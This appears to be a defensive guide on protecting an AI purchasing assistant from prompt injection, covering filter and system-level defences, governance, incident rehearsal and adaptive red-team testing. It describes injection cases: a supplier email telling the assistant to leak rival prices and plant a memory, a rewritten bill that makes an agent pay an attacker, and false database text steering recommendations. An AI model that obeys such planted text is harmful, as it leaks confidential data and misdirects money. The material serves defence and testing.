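When the assistant proposes a tool call, AttriGuard pauses it and has another model rewrite the outside text to keep the facts but remove the instructions. The model turns code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into descriptions. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text says someone should send it. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting. AttriGuard then runs the same assistant again with the same request and earlier actions, but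 with the rewritten text. If the assistant proposes an equivalent call, the original goes ahead. If it proposes the same tool with different details, a separate model decides whether the call still fits the user's request. Otherwise, AttriGuard blocks the call.

He, Zhu and colleagues compared AttriGuard with CaMeL on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They left out attacks that only change what the assistant says and cases where the user had told the assistant to obey a document, because AttriGuard is not designed to stop either.

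| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Average time per task under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | 11 seconds |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0% | 165 seconds |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 32 seconds |

AttriGuard probably doesn't make an assistant better at its job, despite the result in the first column. The reported loss in performance is about 3% overall, and on another model the assistant completed 54% of tasks with AttriGuard, compared with 60% without a defence. But AttriGuard clearly reduced task completion less than CaMeL did here, and it added less delay.

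AttriGuard does not guarantee protection. The researchers tested it with an automated attack search that had full knowledge of the defence and 200 tries per case. Under the stricter setting, the search still found working attacks in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini and 6 of 61 on Llama 3.3. The same search beat MELON, an earlier check that also runs the assistant twice, in 50 of 61 cases on Gemini. AttriGuard is a promising extra check for an assistant that has to act on what it reads, but it shouldn't be a company's only protection when an assistant that reads strangers' emails can also access every contract.

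### One supplier email in two designs

Suppose a steel supplier emails the purchasing assistant an ordinary question about payment terms. The email also contains a hidden instruction to find what rival suppliers charge, send the prices to a private address, and remember this supplier as the company's preferred source of steel.

In the original design, the model follows the instruction in the email. It searches the contracts through the purchasing manager's account, finds three rivals' prices and emails them to the private address. It saves the note about the preferred supplier, then answers the question about payment terms. In the morning the supplier has a correct reply, and nobody in purchasing has a reason to investigate.

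A restricted design can use CaMeL's fixed plan along with FIDES's limited answers and reader lists, without needing the code of either:

1. Mail software checks that the email really came from the domain it names and matches the sender to a supplier on record. It sends everything else to a buyer.
2. A model with no tools reads the email and fills in a form with the type of question, chosen from a short list, and an order number.
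3. Ordinary software checks that the order belongs to this supplier and fetches the supplier's own contract and orders, using a credential that opens nothing else. It leaves out the buyers' private notes.
4. Another model without tools writes a reply from the form and those records.
5. Mail software sends the reply to the address on record, as plain text with no images or links.

Even if the hidden instruction completely fools the model that reads the email, that model can do no more than choose the wrong type of question or enter another order number. The form has no field for a private address, and the software has not fetched any rival's contract. If the form says "prices" instead of "payment terms", the supplier receives its own prices, which it already knows. Nothing in the process can save a memory. An injection in an appendix to the contract would reach the model that writes the reply,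 but that model has seen only this supplier's records and cannot choose who receives them.

Some harm remains possible. A criminal who has taken over the supplier's mailbox could learn the supplier's terms with the company. A supplier could lie about a delivery date, and the false date would enter the production schedule if the company later let the assistant update it. The email also stays in the mailbox, so when Priya asks the chat assistant to compare steel suppliers the next morning, retrieval may include it and the hidden text may bias the answer. In the restricted design, the chat assistant has no email tool and loads no outside images, so the prices stay inside the company, but Priya could still choose the wrong supplier. For such comparisons, the company could restrict retrieval to order records that its own staff entered.

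The same limits stop the assistant from doing work that people valued:

| Task | Original design | Restricted design |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a supplier its own payment terms or order status | Automatic | Automatic |
| Answer a company that is not yet a supplier | Automatic | A buyer answers |
| Reply to a new address that a supplier gives in an email | Automatic | A buyer checks the address and updates the record |
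| Answer an unusual question that fits no type on the form | Automatic, with mixed results | A buyer answers |
| Complete a form the supplier attached | Automatic | A buyer completes it |
| Compare several suppliers' prices | By email or in chat | In chat only, for staff |
| Learn a supplier's preferences from its emails | Automatic | A buyer enters them |

### Do the limits remove what makes the assistant useful?

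People who object to strict limits can point to the lower half of that table. Suppose the original assistant handled 9,000 of the 10,000 daily emails and the restricted one handles 7,500. If a buyer needs two minutes for each of the other 1,500, the company needs 50 extra hours of work a day, more than six people's time. An assistant is also appealing because it can handle requests nobody planned for, and restricting it to a form with a short list of question types removes that ability.

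*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) supports the objection. It examined 41 defences and found that most cannot support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. Strict limits can even make a company less safe. OpenAI warns in its guide that controls that get in the way of legitimate work push people towards tools with less oversight. For example, none of the restrictions in this design apply when a buyer pastes contracts into a personal chatbot account.

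Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual tests exaggerate how much security policies reduce task completion. These tests show losses of up to 30% in completed tasks, but they count a task as failed whenever a policy blocks a step, and compare the result with an unprotected agent that may do anything. Few companies would run such an agent, and many products ask a person to approve every consequential action. When Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals instead, basic labelling reduced them by a factor of up to 1.5 on AgentDojo with no loss of completed tasks. A planner that knew the policies and could work around them reduced approvals further. Kolluri and colleagues mostly work for Microsoft, which develops FIDES, but their point about the comparison is sound. It applies less well to the purchasing assistant, which ran at night with nobody approving its actions.

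The loss in task completion also shrinks as models improve. On a set of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced completion by about 22 percentage points on average across five models, but by only about 13 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models write better plans, but some of the loss will remain because they cannot plan for an instruction they are not allowed to read.

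Looser designs recover some of the lost work but let more attacks through. *CapLite* (2026) compared defences for agents that run on small models. Three of the more permissive ones completed 6 to 12 percentage points more tasks under attack than the strict CapLite design, but let through 214 to 676 attacks. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935, and CapLite let through none. CapLite completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with less than a fifth of the tokens, so at least part of the expense of strict designs is avoidable.

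The objection is strongest for a general assistant whose users want it to follow the instructions in a document. No design described here can make that safe when a stranger may have written the document. The objection is weaker for the purchasing assistant, because suppliers mostly ask the same few things, and the company can deal with the exceptions one at a time. For example, a separate assistant with access only to public information about becoming a supplier could answer companies that aren't yet suppliers. It would read strangers' email and reply to it, but it would have no access to private data, so it would satisfy the Rule of Two. If 1,000 of the 1,500 extra emails come from such companies, the buyers' additional work falls from 50 hours a day to under 17.

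Before restricting the assistant, the company can sort a few weeks of old requests by what the assistant had to read and do for each, to see how many tasks each limit would block. It can then relax the limits where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, such as sending a supplier the wrong opening hours. A human buyer should still handle new delivery addresses and changed bank details, even if that is slow, because otherwise a stranger could use text the assistant reads to redirect the company's goods or money.

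## Assigning owners, approvals, monitoring and response

The purchasing assistant's limits protect the company only while somebody maintains them. A buyer may ask for one more tool, an update may let an existing tool do more, or the manager who built the assistant may leave. Layered governance combines technical limits with assigned responsibility, approval, monitoring and response. Unlike a filter that checks whether text looks malicious, it does not depend on recognising each attack. The company decides what the assistant may do, who accepts the remaining risk, what evidence to keep and what people do after a failure.

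| | Point filter | Layered governance |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One text going into or out of the model | The assistant's data, tools and actions, and the people responsible for them |
| Timing | When the text arrives or leaves | Before launch, at each action, after an incident and at every change |
| Owner | Usually the vendor or the security team | A named manager who can accept the risk or stop the assistant |
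| Failure mode | Misses an attack or blocks genuine mail | People approve without reading, ignore logs or let limits lapse |
| Response to a new attack | Somebody learns of the attack, then adds a rule or retrains the classifier | Existing limits still apply while staff contain the damage and close the gap |

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies abroad, describes a similar hypothetical case. A company lets an agent handle procurement approvals and messages to vendors, gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted account. A filter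 on incoming email would not have helped, because the attacker came in through the tool. Regular permission reviews could have limited the damage.

### What is binding and what is advice

Most published guidance on governing AI agents is voluntary. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, but it regulates products, not how a customer deploys an agent. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, reports that since 11 September manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn their national response team when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, and 72 hours to send a fuller report. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The company in the example might have to report a flaw in a machine it sells, but the Act does not require it to report one in its purchasing assistant. Data protection law and the company's own contracts may still require it to report a leak,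 whether or not AI was involved.

The six agencies' guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, includes a disclaimer that it is general material and not legal advice. Its strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out an assistant that reads confidential contracts. But the agencies also recommend expanding an agent's access in stages, so the company could start with order status and add payment terms after the first stage has worked for some months.

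The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, published in early August (OWASP, 2026), is also advice. Prompt injection is still first on the list. Excessive agency, which means giving an agent more tools, access or freedom than its job needs, rose from sixth to third. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP considers it most effective to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go.

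The agencies and OWASP largely agree on technical limits, but the agencies write more about the organisation, including legal accountability and incident plans. The agencies list more than a hundred practices without ranking them, and OWASP's document runs to 122 pages. A small company could begin with the nine-point checklist in Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and add an owner and an incident plan, which the checklist lacks. Citadelo sells security testing, which is one of the nine points. Another point is to run every tool with the user's own permissions. The purchasing assistant can't do this at night, when it acts on a stranger's email and no employee is signed in, so it needs the narrow single-supplier credential instead.

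NIST has several relevant projects, most of them unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, which US agencies now call "super intelligence". NIST proposes versions for assistants and agents, but the only draft on the project page is an outline about predictive AI. NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, which is open for comment until 18 December. A company deploying an assistant this winter can't wait for the final versions, but it can follow the agencies' advice to manage agents under its existing security rules.

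### An owner and a one-page plan

The purchasing manager built the assistant and benefits when it handles more mail, so someone more senior should decide whether the risk is acceptable. A leak of every supplier's prices could cost the company far more than the purchasing department's budget. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, recommends using registers of technology risks to inform the company's overall risk profile, so that senior leaders can oversee them.

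The plan below assigns each duty to one role. The company would name a person and a deputy for each duty, since the assistant runs at night and through holidays.

| Duty | Responsible | What enforces it, or shows that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk and decide whether the assistant runs | Operations director | A signed entry in the risk register, which expires after six months |
| Approve data sources and tools | Purchasing manager, with the security team's agreement | Software refuses any source, tool or version not on the approved list |
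| Keep permissions narrow | IT engineer | A monthly comparison of actual access with the approved list |
| Approve new addresses and bank details | Two named buyers | The supplier database rejects a change that has no approval record |
| Read alerts and review logs | Security team; on-call engineer at night | Response times to planted test alerts |
| Stop the assistant in an emergency | On-call engineer, without asking permission first | A rehearsal every three months |
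| Follow vendors' changes and incidents | IT contract manager | A dated record of each change notice and the review it led to |
| Notify suppliers and authorities | Company lawyer | A contact list and draft notices |

The last column shows which policies are written down but not enforced. A company may require approval for changes to a supplier's bank details, but if that rule appears only in the staff handbook or the system prompt, a hijacked assistant can ignore it. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition of the list, advises checking permission in the system that carries out the action instead of letting the model decide whether it is allowed. An engineer can test the rule by trying to change a dummy supplier's account number without approval. If the database accepts the change, the rule is not enforced.

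Software can't enforce every duty. It can't make a director think about a risk before signing off on it, and an expiry date on the approval only forces the director to look at the risk again. The plan should mark duties that software can't enforce as dependent on people, so that nobody counts them as technical protection.

### Approving tools and reviewing every change

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a list of approved tools that specifies the version of each. For each tool, the purchasing company should record what it can read, what it can change, where it can send data and who requested the tool. Reviewers should also read the description the model uses to determine what the tool is for. The agencies warn that AI agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a vendor could get its tool used for the wrong tasks by praising it in the description.

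The company depends on vendors for much of this. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, separates the responsibilities of AI providers and their customers in its incident response framework. The company should ask each vendor for notice of new features and permissions, prompt warning of security incidents, access to logs and an emergency contact who is available at night. A small tool vendor may agree to all of this, but Microsoft is unlikely to rewrite its terms for one manufacturer. For Copilot, the company therefore has to follow the published change notices and know which features it can switch off itself. During the months Microsoft took to close the routes in ReLeak, a customer that couldn't switch off the affected features could only have stopped using the product.

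Changes to the model or its tools can invalidate the approval given at launch. A new model, for example, may resist injections better but call tools more often. After any change, the engineer should compare permissions with the approved list, run a few hundred old emails through the assistant and repeat the harmless checks that show which sources reach the model. The engineer should keep the previous version available until the results are in.

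Vendors sometimes change hosted models without letting customers return to the previous version. The owner must then either accept the new version before the checks finish or send the mail to buyers in the meantime. It is better to settle this when signing the contract than on the day of an update.

### Which actions need a person's consent

Citadelo's summary recommends human confirmation for high-impact actions, including sending, deleting, paying and changing permissions. Confirming every email would overwhelm the purchasing company. The restricted assistant sends about 7,500 replies a day, and approving them would take 31 hours even at 15 seconds each, which is too little time to judge a reply about contract terms.

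The agencies suggest sorting actions by their potential impact, likelihood and whether the company can reverse them. Telling a supplier its own order status does little harm if it goes wrong, and the mail software sets the recipient, so the assistant can do this alone. A change of bank details could send a large payment to a thief who moves it on within hours, so a buyer should approve each change. The agencies add that the people who design or run the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an injection could make the model treat a particular change as routine.

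They suggest having several AI agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when stakes are high. This would save buyers time, but Yang found that AI judges tend to miss the same dangerous actions as each other, so the purchasing company shouldn't use them in place of a buyer for bank details.

Suppose Priya is one of the two buyers who approve these changes. Her screen should show the old account number, the new one and the original email, taken directly from the database and the mailbox. If the assistant writes the explanation, an injection can influence what she reads. She should also phone the supplier on a number already on file, since the email may give a false one. At five minutes each, 40 changes a day take the two buyers a little over three hours combined.

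Even so, Priya may start to approve changes without reading them. If only one request in a thousand is fraudulent, nothing bad will usually happen when she skips the phone call. The company can measure this by planting false requests that the database will discard. If the buyers approve 8 of 20 planted changes, they catch only 60% of bad changes of that kind.

That share affects any safeguard that sends doubtful cases to a person. The judge in Yang's study missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't, so it referred 8.4% to a person. If reviewers stopped 60% of those referred actions, about 4.8% of dangerous actions would still get through (1.4% + 0.4 × 8.4%).

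If the buyers do badly, more training may help, but giving them fewer requests would probably help more. The company could let suppliers change their own details through a website with a secure login, so buyers handle only the cases where a supplier can't use it.

### Logs that somebody reads

After an incident, the company will need to know which text the assistant read and what it did next. For every task, the log should record the email that started it, the documents retrieved, each tool call and its details, the credential used, any refusal or approval, and the versions of the model and tools. The retrieval software and the tools should write these entries, because a model's own list of sources is poor evidence. Slack AI's answer, for example, cited only the user's private channel when the attacker's text came from another channel.

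The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise preventing agents from writing to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. Staff access to logs needs limits too, because a log that stores the full text of contracts is a second copy of the data the company is trying to protect. Recording references to the documents is usually enough.

At 10,000 emails a day, nobody will read the whole log. The agencies acknowledge that agents' logs are often large and repetitive, which makes useful signals hard to find. The purchasing assistant's limits make those signals easier to find, because several events should never occur in normal work. For example, one task should never open two suppliers' contracts, and no reply should go to an address outside the supplier database. An alert for either will rarely be false. Changes in volume, such as one supplier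 sending fifty questions in a night, are more ambiguous and can wait until morning.

These alerts won't catch an attacker who stays within the assistant's permissions, as in the agencies' procurement example. The security team should also review a small random sample of successful tasks each week, and compare the log with records the assistant doesn't control, such as the mail server's list of sent messages.

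The security team can check whether anyone reads the alerts by having a test account try to open a dummy contract at an unannounced time. If nobody reads a Friday night alert until Monday morning, the log can still help an investigation, but the team would be too late to stop a theft in progress.

### Rehearsing a bad night

An incident plan has to cover hijacked assistants explicitly, because some guidance leaves them out of its definition of an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. The document concentrates on significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. A footnote classes actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so they count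 as ordinary cybersecurity incidents instead. An engineer responding to an incident may not know whether the assistant obeyed an attacker or made its own mistake, so the purchasing company should use one plan for both.

The plan should include options between doing nothing and switching everything off. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends preparing a decision tree in advance to show what the company can isolate without stopping its work, and the consequences of doing nothing. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that a company that can't see how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than necessary. If the purchasing company stopped all automatic replies, its buyers would face up to 7,500 more emails a day, or 250 hours of work. The company should therefore be able to suspend a single tool, or let the assistant draft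 replies without sending them.

Suppose the company has added a tool that uses a small language model to convert suppliers' PDF attachments to text. An update to the tool comes with a request for access to the contract folder and to outside servers.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 16:00 | An engineer accepts the update without the required review. |
| Wednesday, 01:40 | A PDF with hidden instructions arrives. The tool opens five suppliers' contracts and sends two of them to an unfamiliar server. |
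| 01:41 | An alert fires because one task has opened several suppliers' contracts. Software suspends the tool and calls the on-call engineer. |
| 01:55 | The engineer revokes the tool's credentials and stops automatic replies. New mail waits in a queue. |
| 02:10 | The engineer saves the logs, the email, and the tool's version and settings. |
| 02:40 | The engineer replaces every other password and key stored on the same server. |
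| 03:30 | Network records show that two contracts left the company. |
| 08:00 | The operations director, the security team and the lawyer decide whom to notify. Buyers answer urgent mail, and the contract manager contacts the tool's vendor. |
| 11:00 | The security team removes the PDF from the mailbox, searches for other copies and checks the assistant's saved memories. |
| 15:00 | The same PDF does no harm in a test copy without the tool. The director approves a restart in that form. |
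| The following week | The team changes the software so that an unapproved version of a tool can't run. |

The limits on the main assistant did not prevent this theft because the new tool had its own access. Monitoring kept the loss to two contracts, which is still serious for the two suppliers. An attacker who opened one contract per task would not have triggered the 01:41 alert, and the company might have learned of the theft much later from its network records. If the network had allowed each tool to contact only the servers on an approved list, it would have stopped the theft in either case.

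People often overlook the clean-up at 11:00. If the PDF is left in the mailbox, the chat assistant can still retrieve it, and changing passwords doesn't remove a planted memory.

A rehearsal shows how long these steps take. The engineer may find that nobody knows which programs share a key, or that replacing it stops the payroll system. The rehearsal should include a night when the usual engineer is away and end with a restart, because a company that has practised only the shutdown may bring the assistant back with the same tool and access.

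The company should also investigate attempts that its limits blocked. NIST, NSA and CISA define near misses for uninstructed actions, and the same idea is useful for injections. If the tool had tried to open the contracts and failed, nothing would have leaked, but the update would still have been unreviewed and someone would still have known how to exploit it.

### Does governance reduce incidents?

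The guidance offers little direct evidence that it works. The six agencies give no figures for the effect of their recommendations and describe the methods for evaluating agents as still developing. In March, NIST (2026) reported on three workshops and a literature review about monitoring AI after deployment. It found gaps, open questions and repeated calls for more guidance.

OWASP has more data than the others. According to Citadelo, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and gave the incident data a quarter of the weight in its ranking. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

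The low count may mean that defences work, as OWASP suggests, that criminals seldom try injections, as Proofpoint suspects, or that victims don't notice them, which is likely with attacks like EchoLeak. Vulnerability databases record flaws but little about how the affected companies were run, so they can't show which explanation is right. They also can't separate the effect of assigning an owner or requiring approval from the effect of using a better model.

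In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, a written approval policy more than halved the harmful outcomes, which is some evidence for one part of governance. But the tests measured how the model behaved with the policy, not how a company behaves when its buyers have forty requests to get through. Saul claims in the slides that the teams that respond well "did the governance work when it was boring". Saul has seen many incidents, but the slides' closing advice includes no numbers to support this judgement.

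The technical parts of governance need less statistical support. A revoked credential stops working regardless of what someone writes in an email, and a database that requires an approval record will reject a change without one. The parts that depend on people have a less certain benefit, which will vary between companies. The purchasing company can measure this benefit by tracking how many planted changes its buyers catch, how long test alerts go unread, and how long it takes to replace every key. If the buyers still approve 8 of 20 false bank details after six months, the company should stop counting their approval as a strong control and move those changes to a system that checks the supplier's identity.

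## Testing the whole system against an attacker that adapts

The design of the restricted purchasing assistant looks safe, but the company can't know that the software matches the design until someone attacks it. Red teaming means attacking one's own system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The company should do this before launch and after any change that could affect what an attacker can reach.

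### Setting up the test

The operations director should approve the test in writing. The contract manager should check that each vendor's terms allow it, because some of the attacks will run on vendors' servers. The security team then builds a copy of the assistant with invented suppliers and contracts and no connection to real mailboxes. If every invented contract has a different price, the team can tell which contract a leaked price came from.

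*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents in a copy of this kind and restored the copy to the same state before every attempt, so that a memory planted by one attack could not help the next one succeed. It also defined success before each test and used a program to check the agent's answer and any changes the agent had made.

The team should report each harmful outcome separately. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five attacks that succeeded against an agent 57% of the time on average. One made the agent send a harmless email, while another made it steal and delete the user's largest files. The average doesn't show which of these the agent was more likely to do.

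The test should include every layer that will protect the real assistant, including the buyers who approve changes. To measure what a defence contributes, the team can run the same cases under three conditions, as LaunchSafe Research did in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026):

- no defence, standard attack
- defence on, standard attack
- defence on, attack adapted to the defence

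LaunchSafe tested Progent, in which a language model writes rules about which actions are permitted and ordinary software enforces them. The adapted attack targeted the model that writes the rules. In the purchasing assistant, the equivalent targets are the chat assistant and the model that fills in the form.

The team also has to decide what the attacker knows and how many tries it gets. A supplier who can see replies to its own emails is a realistic attacker. It is safer to assume that the supplier also knows the system's design, since a former employee could have described it. A short test can miss failures that take many rounds to appear. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed all their secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also disclosed everything.

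Finally, the team should measure how much ordinary work the assistant completes, both with and without attacks. Completed work doesn't mean an attack failed, though. In one of the tests by Chen and colleagues, 194 attacks changed something in an application, and the agent still finished the user's task in 182 of them.

### AutoDojo: ten defences against rewritten attacks

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to automate this kind of test. The attacker controls some text that the agent will read, such as part of a bill, and learns only how often the injection succeeds. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running or what the user will ask.

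AutoDojo starts each search with existing attacks, ranked by how many user requests each one succeeded on. In each of six rounds, a language model uses the ranking to guess what kind of defence is in use and writes a new injection, usually by revising or combining earlier ones. AutoDojo then returns the best injection it has written.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences in three classes. Prompt-level defences mark outside text or remind the model not to obey it, filters remove suspicious text, and system-level defences limit what the agent can do. The table gives the results for an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Each of the 389 test cases pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and attack success is the share of cases in which the attacker achieved that goal.

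| Defence | Class | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompt-level | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt-level | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
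| Progent | System-level | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | System-level | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

PIGuard blocked every static attack, but more than a quarter of the adaptive ones succeeded. In one case, a user asked the agent to pay a bill. The static attack put a message to the AI assistant inside the bill, and PIGuard removed most of it. AutoDojo instead wrote payment details and a notice that the payee's account had changed. Neither was phrased as a command, so PIGuard let the whole bill through and the agent paid the attacker. Adaptive attacks on PIGuard succeeded in 56.3% of the banking cases, which are the closest to purchasing, compared with 8.6% of the travel cases.

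For some weak defences, the adaptive figure is lower than the static one because AutoDojo has to return a text it wrote itself. A real attacker could use the old text, so the higher of the two figures is the better guide.

The system-level defences held up much better. DRIFT uses a model to check whether the agent's actions fit a plan. The adaptive attack more than doubled its failure rate, but only to 6.4%. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed less than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. ROPE blocks sensitive values, such as a payee's account number, when they come from outside text. It completed far more tasks than CaMeL, but members of the same team developed it, so an independent test would be useful. In the table, Progent also appears to reduce task completion only slightly, but on a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks it completed only 6.7%, compared with 46.7%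 for the undefended agent.

GPT-4o-mini is an old and easily fooled model, so the 28% figure does not predict how often PIGuard would fail with a current one. On four other models, the adaptive attack got past PIGuard in 0.8% to 10.5% of cases. The lowest figure was for Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted the static attack 99.7% of the time with no defence. PIGuard was the same in both tests, so the GPT-4o-mini result does show that a filter can block every attack in a standard test and still miss the same attacks after they are rewritten.

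The low figures for newer models don't prove that those models are safe either, because the attacker had only six rounds. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, attack success rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve. But when Ma and colleagues gave the attacker PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the attacker focused on getting past the filter and wrote text that steered the agent less effectively. A company should therefore test with both a well-informed attacker and one that sees only results.

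AutoDojo also left out the benchmark's office tasks, which include email, because in more than half of those cases the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. The purchasing company therefore needs its own email scenarios. In some, the user should ask the assistant to act on whatever a document says, since attacks on PIGuard succeeded in 54.2% of such cases, compared with 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything. The higher figure comes from only 24 cases, but undefended agents showed the same pattern.

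### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the team sends 300 injections and none succeeds. If each had the same chance p of succeeding and the trials were independent, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The team can therefore report a 95% upper limit of about 1%, which can be estimated by dividing 3 by the number of trials. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

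The trials also have to differ from one another. If the team sent ten different texts 30 times each, it may have learned little more than it would from ten trials. If each text either works reliably or never works, the upper limit on the share of such texts that work is about 26%.

Repeating a fixed set of attacks gives a more precise estimate of how often those attacks succeed, but it does not put an upper bound on how often an attacker who adapts could succeed. Chen and colleagues tested prompt injections from real websites on 1,024 tasks. Against GPT-5.5, the original texts succeeded on 0.49% of tasks. When a language model could revise them over up to 64 attempts, success rose to 65.23%. CAISI found a similar gap on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while an attack that testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time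 on tasks they had not used to develop it.

The team can still calculate an upper limit on the attacker's success rate by treating each complete search as one trial. If searches on 100 independently chosen scenarios all fail, the team can be 95% confident that the attacker would succeed in no more than about 3% of such scenarios. That limit applies only to the attacker and number of tries tested, so the team needs a new limit for a better attacker model.

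### Why the number of tries has to appear in the result

Suppose the team tests 20 scenarios with 100 attempts each, and 20 of the 2,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 1% whether all 20 successes came from one scenario or each scenario had one. But the attacker beat 5% of scenarios in the first case and all of them in the second.

Even repeating an unchanged attack can raise the success rate per scenario, because a model may respond differently each time. When CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

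A graph of resistance against the number of tries is more useful than either rate alone. Resistance after k tries is the share of scenarios in which the first k tries all failed. The table gives three points from such a graph, calculated from Chen and colleagues' results for a browsing agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Their detector checks each web page before the agent reads it.

| Tries | Resistance without the detector | Resistance with the detector |
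|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 98.6% |
| 8 | 21.1% | 39.7% |
| 64 | 6.5% | 15.8% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 98.6%, but the whole graph shows that the detector mostly delays the attacker. The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 97.9% to 91.2%.

It also matters whether resistance is still falling when a test ends. With the detector on, resistance fell from 30.4% after 16 tries to 15.8% after 64, so a longer test would probably have found more successful attacks. Gemini 4 Argon's resistance was also still falling at the end of the test by Kurakin and colleagues. Resistance that has stayed flat over many tries is more reassuring, although a different attacker might still lower it.

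### A test report for the purchasing assistant

The example below uses invented figures. The company has tested the restricted email assistant and the chat assistant with the filter, alerts and buyers' approvals in place. The attacker is a supplier on record that knows the design and sees replies to its own emails. A current leading model writes the attacks and can revise each one up to 100 times.

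| Harmful outcome | Scenarios | Beaten after 1 try | After 10 | After 100 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier's prices leave the company | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Launch |
| A supplier gets the wrong information about its own order | 40 | 2 | 9 | 16 | Launch, with a weekly check of replies |
| The chat assistant recommends the attacker because of text in an email | 40 | 1 | 7 | 18 | Keep supplier comparisons switched off |
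| A buyer approves false bank details | 20 | 3 | Not tested | Not tested | Fix before launch |

The team also ran 500 old emails through the assistant. It answered 375, 369 of them correctly, and passed the other 125 to buyers. When the team added harmless injections to the emails, the assistant answered 362 correctly.

All 60 searches for rivals' prices failed, which puts an upper limit of about 5% on the success rate. That limit is too high to justify a launch, so the decision rests mainly on a direct check. An engineer used one supplier's credential to request every other contract, and the contract system refused each request. The engineer also tried to send a reply to an unapproved address, and the mail server rejected it. These rules don't depend on an email's wording, so the team only has to confirm that they work and that nothing bypasses them.

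Wrong answers about a supplier's own order are common in the test, but they do little harm and staff can correct them. The false recommendations are more serious because they could influence a large purchase. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) gives a similar example from a travel assistant the consulting firm built for testing. A hotel's database entry falsely claimed that its competitors had lost their licences, and the assistant repeated this to a later customer as fact. The entry was mostly a false statement written in an official style, so a filter that looks for commands to an AI could easily miss it.

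The operations director approves automatic replies about order status once the database rejects any change of bank details that has no record of a phone call to the supplier. Replies about payment terms can follow if the first months go well. Supplier comparisons stay off until the team has tested a version of the chat assistant that uses only records the company's own staff entered.

The approval expires after six months, or sooner if there is an incident or anyone changes the model, its instructions, a tool, a permission, a data source or a way for data to leave. For a small change, the engineer can repeat the direct checks and all saved attacks the same day, then run new searches on the affected scenarios. The direct checks should also run every week, in case a vendor changes something without notice.

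### Errors that hide a weakness

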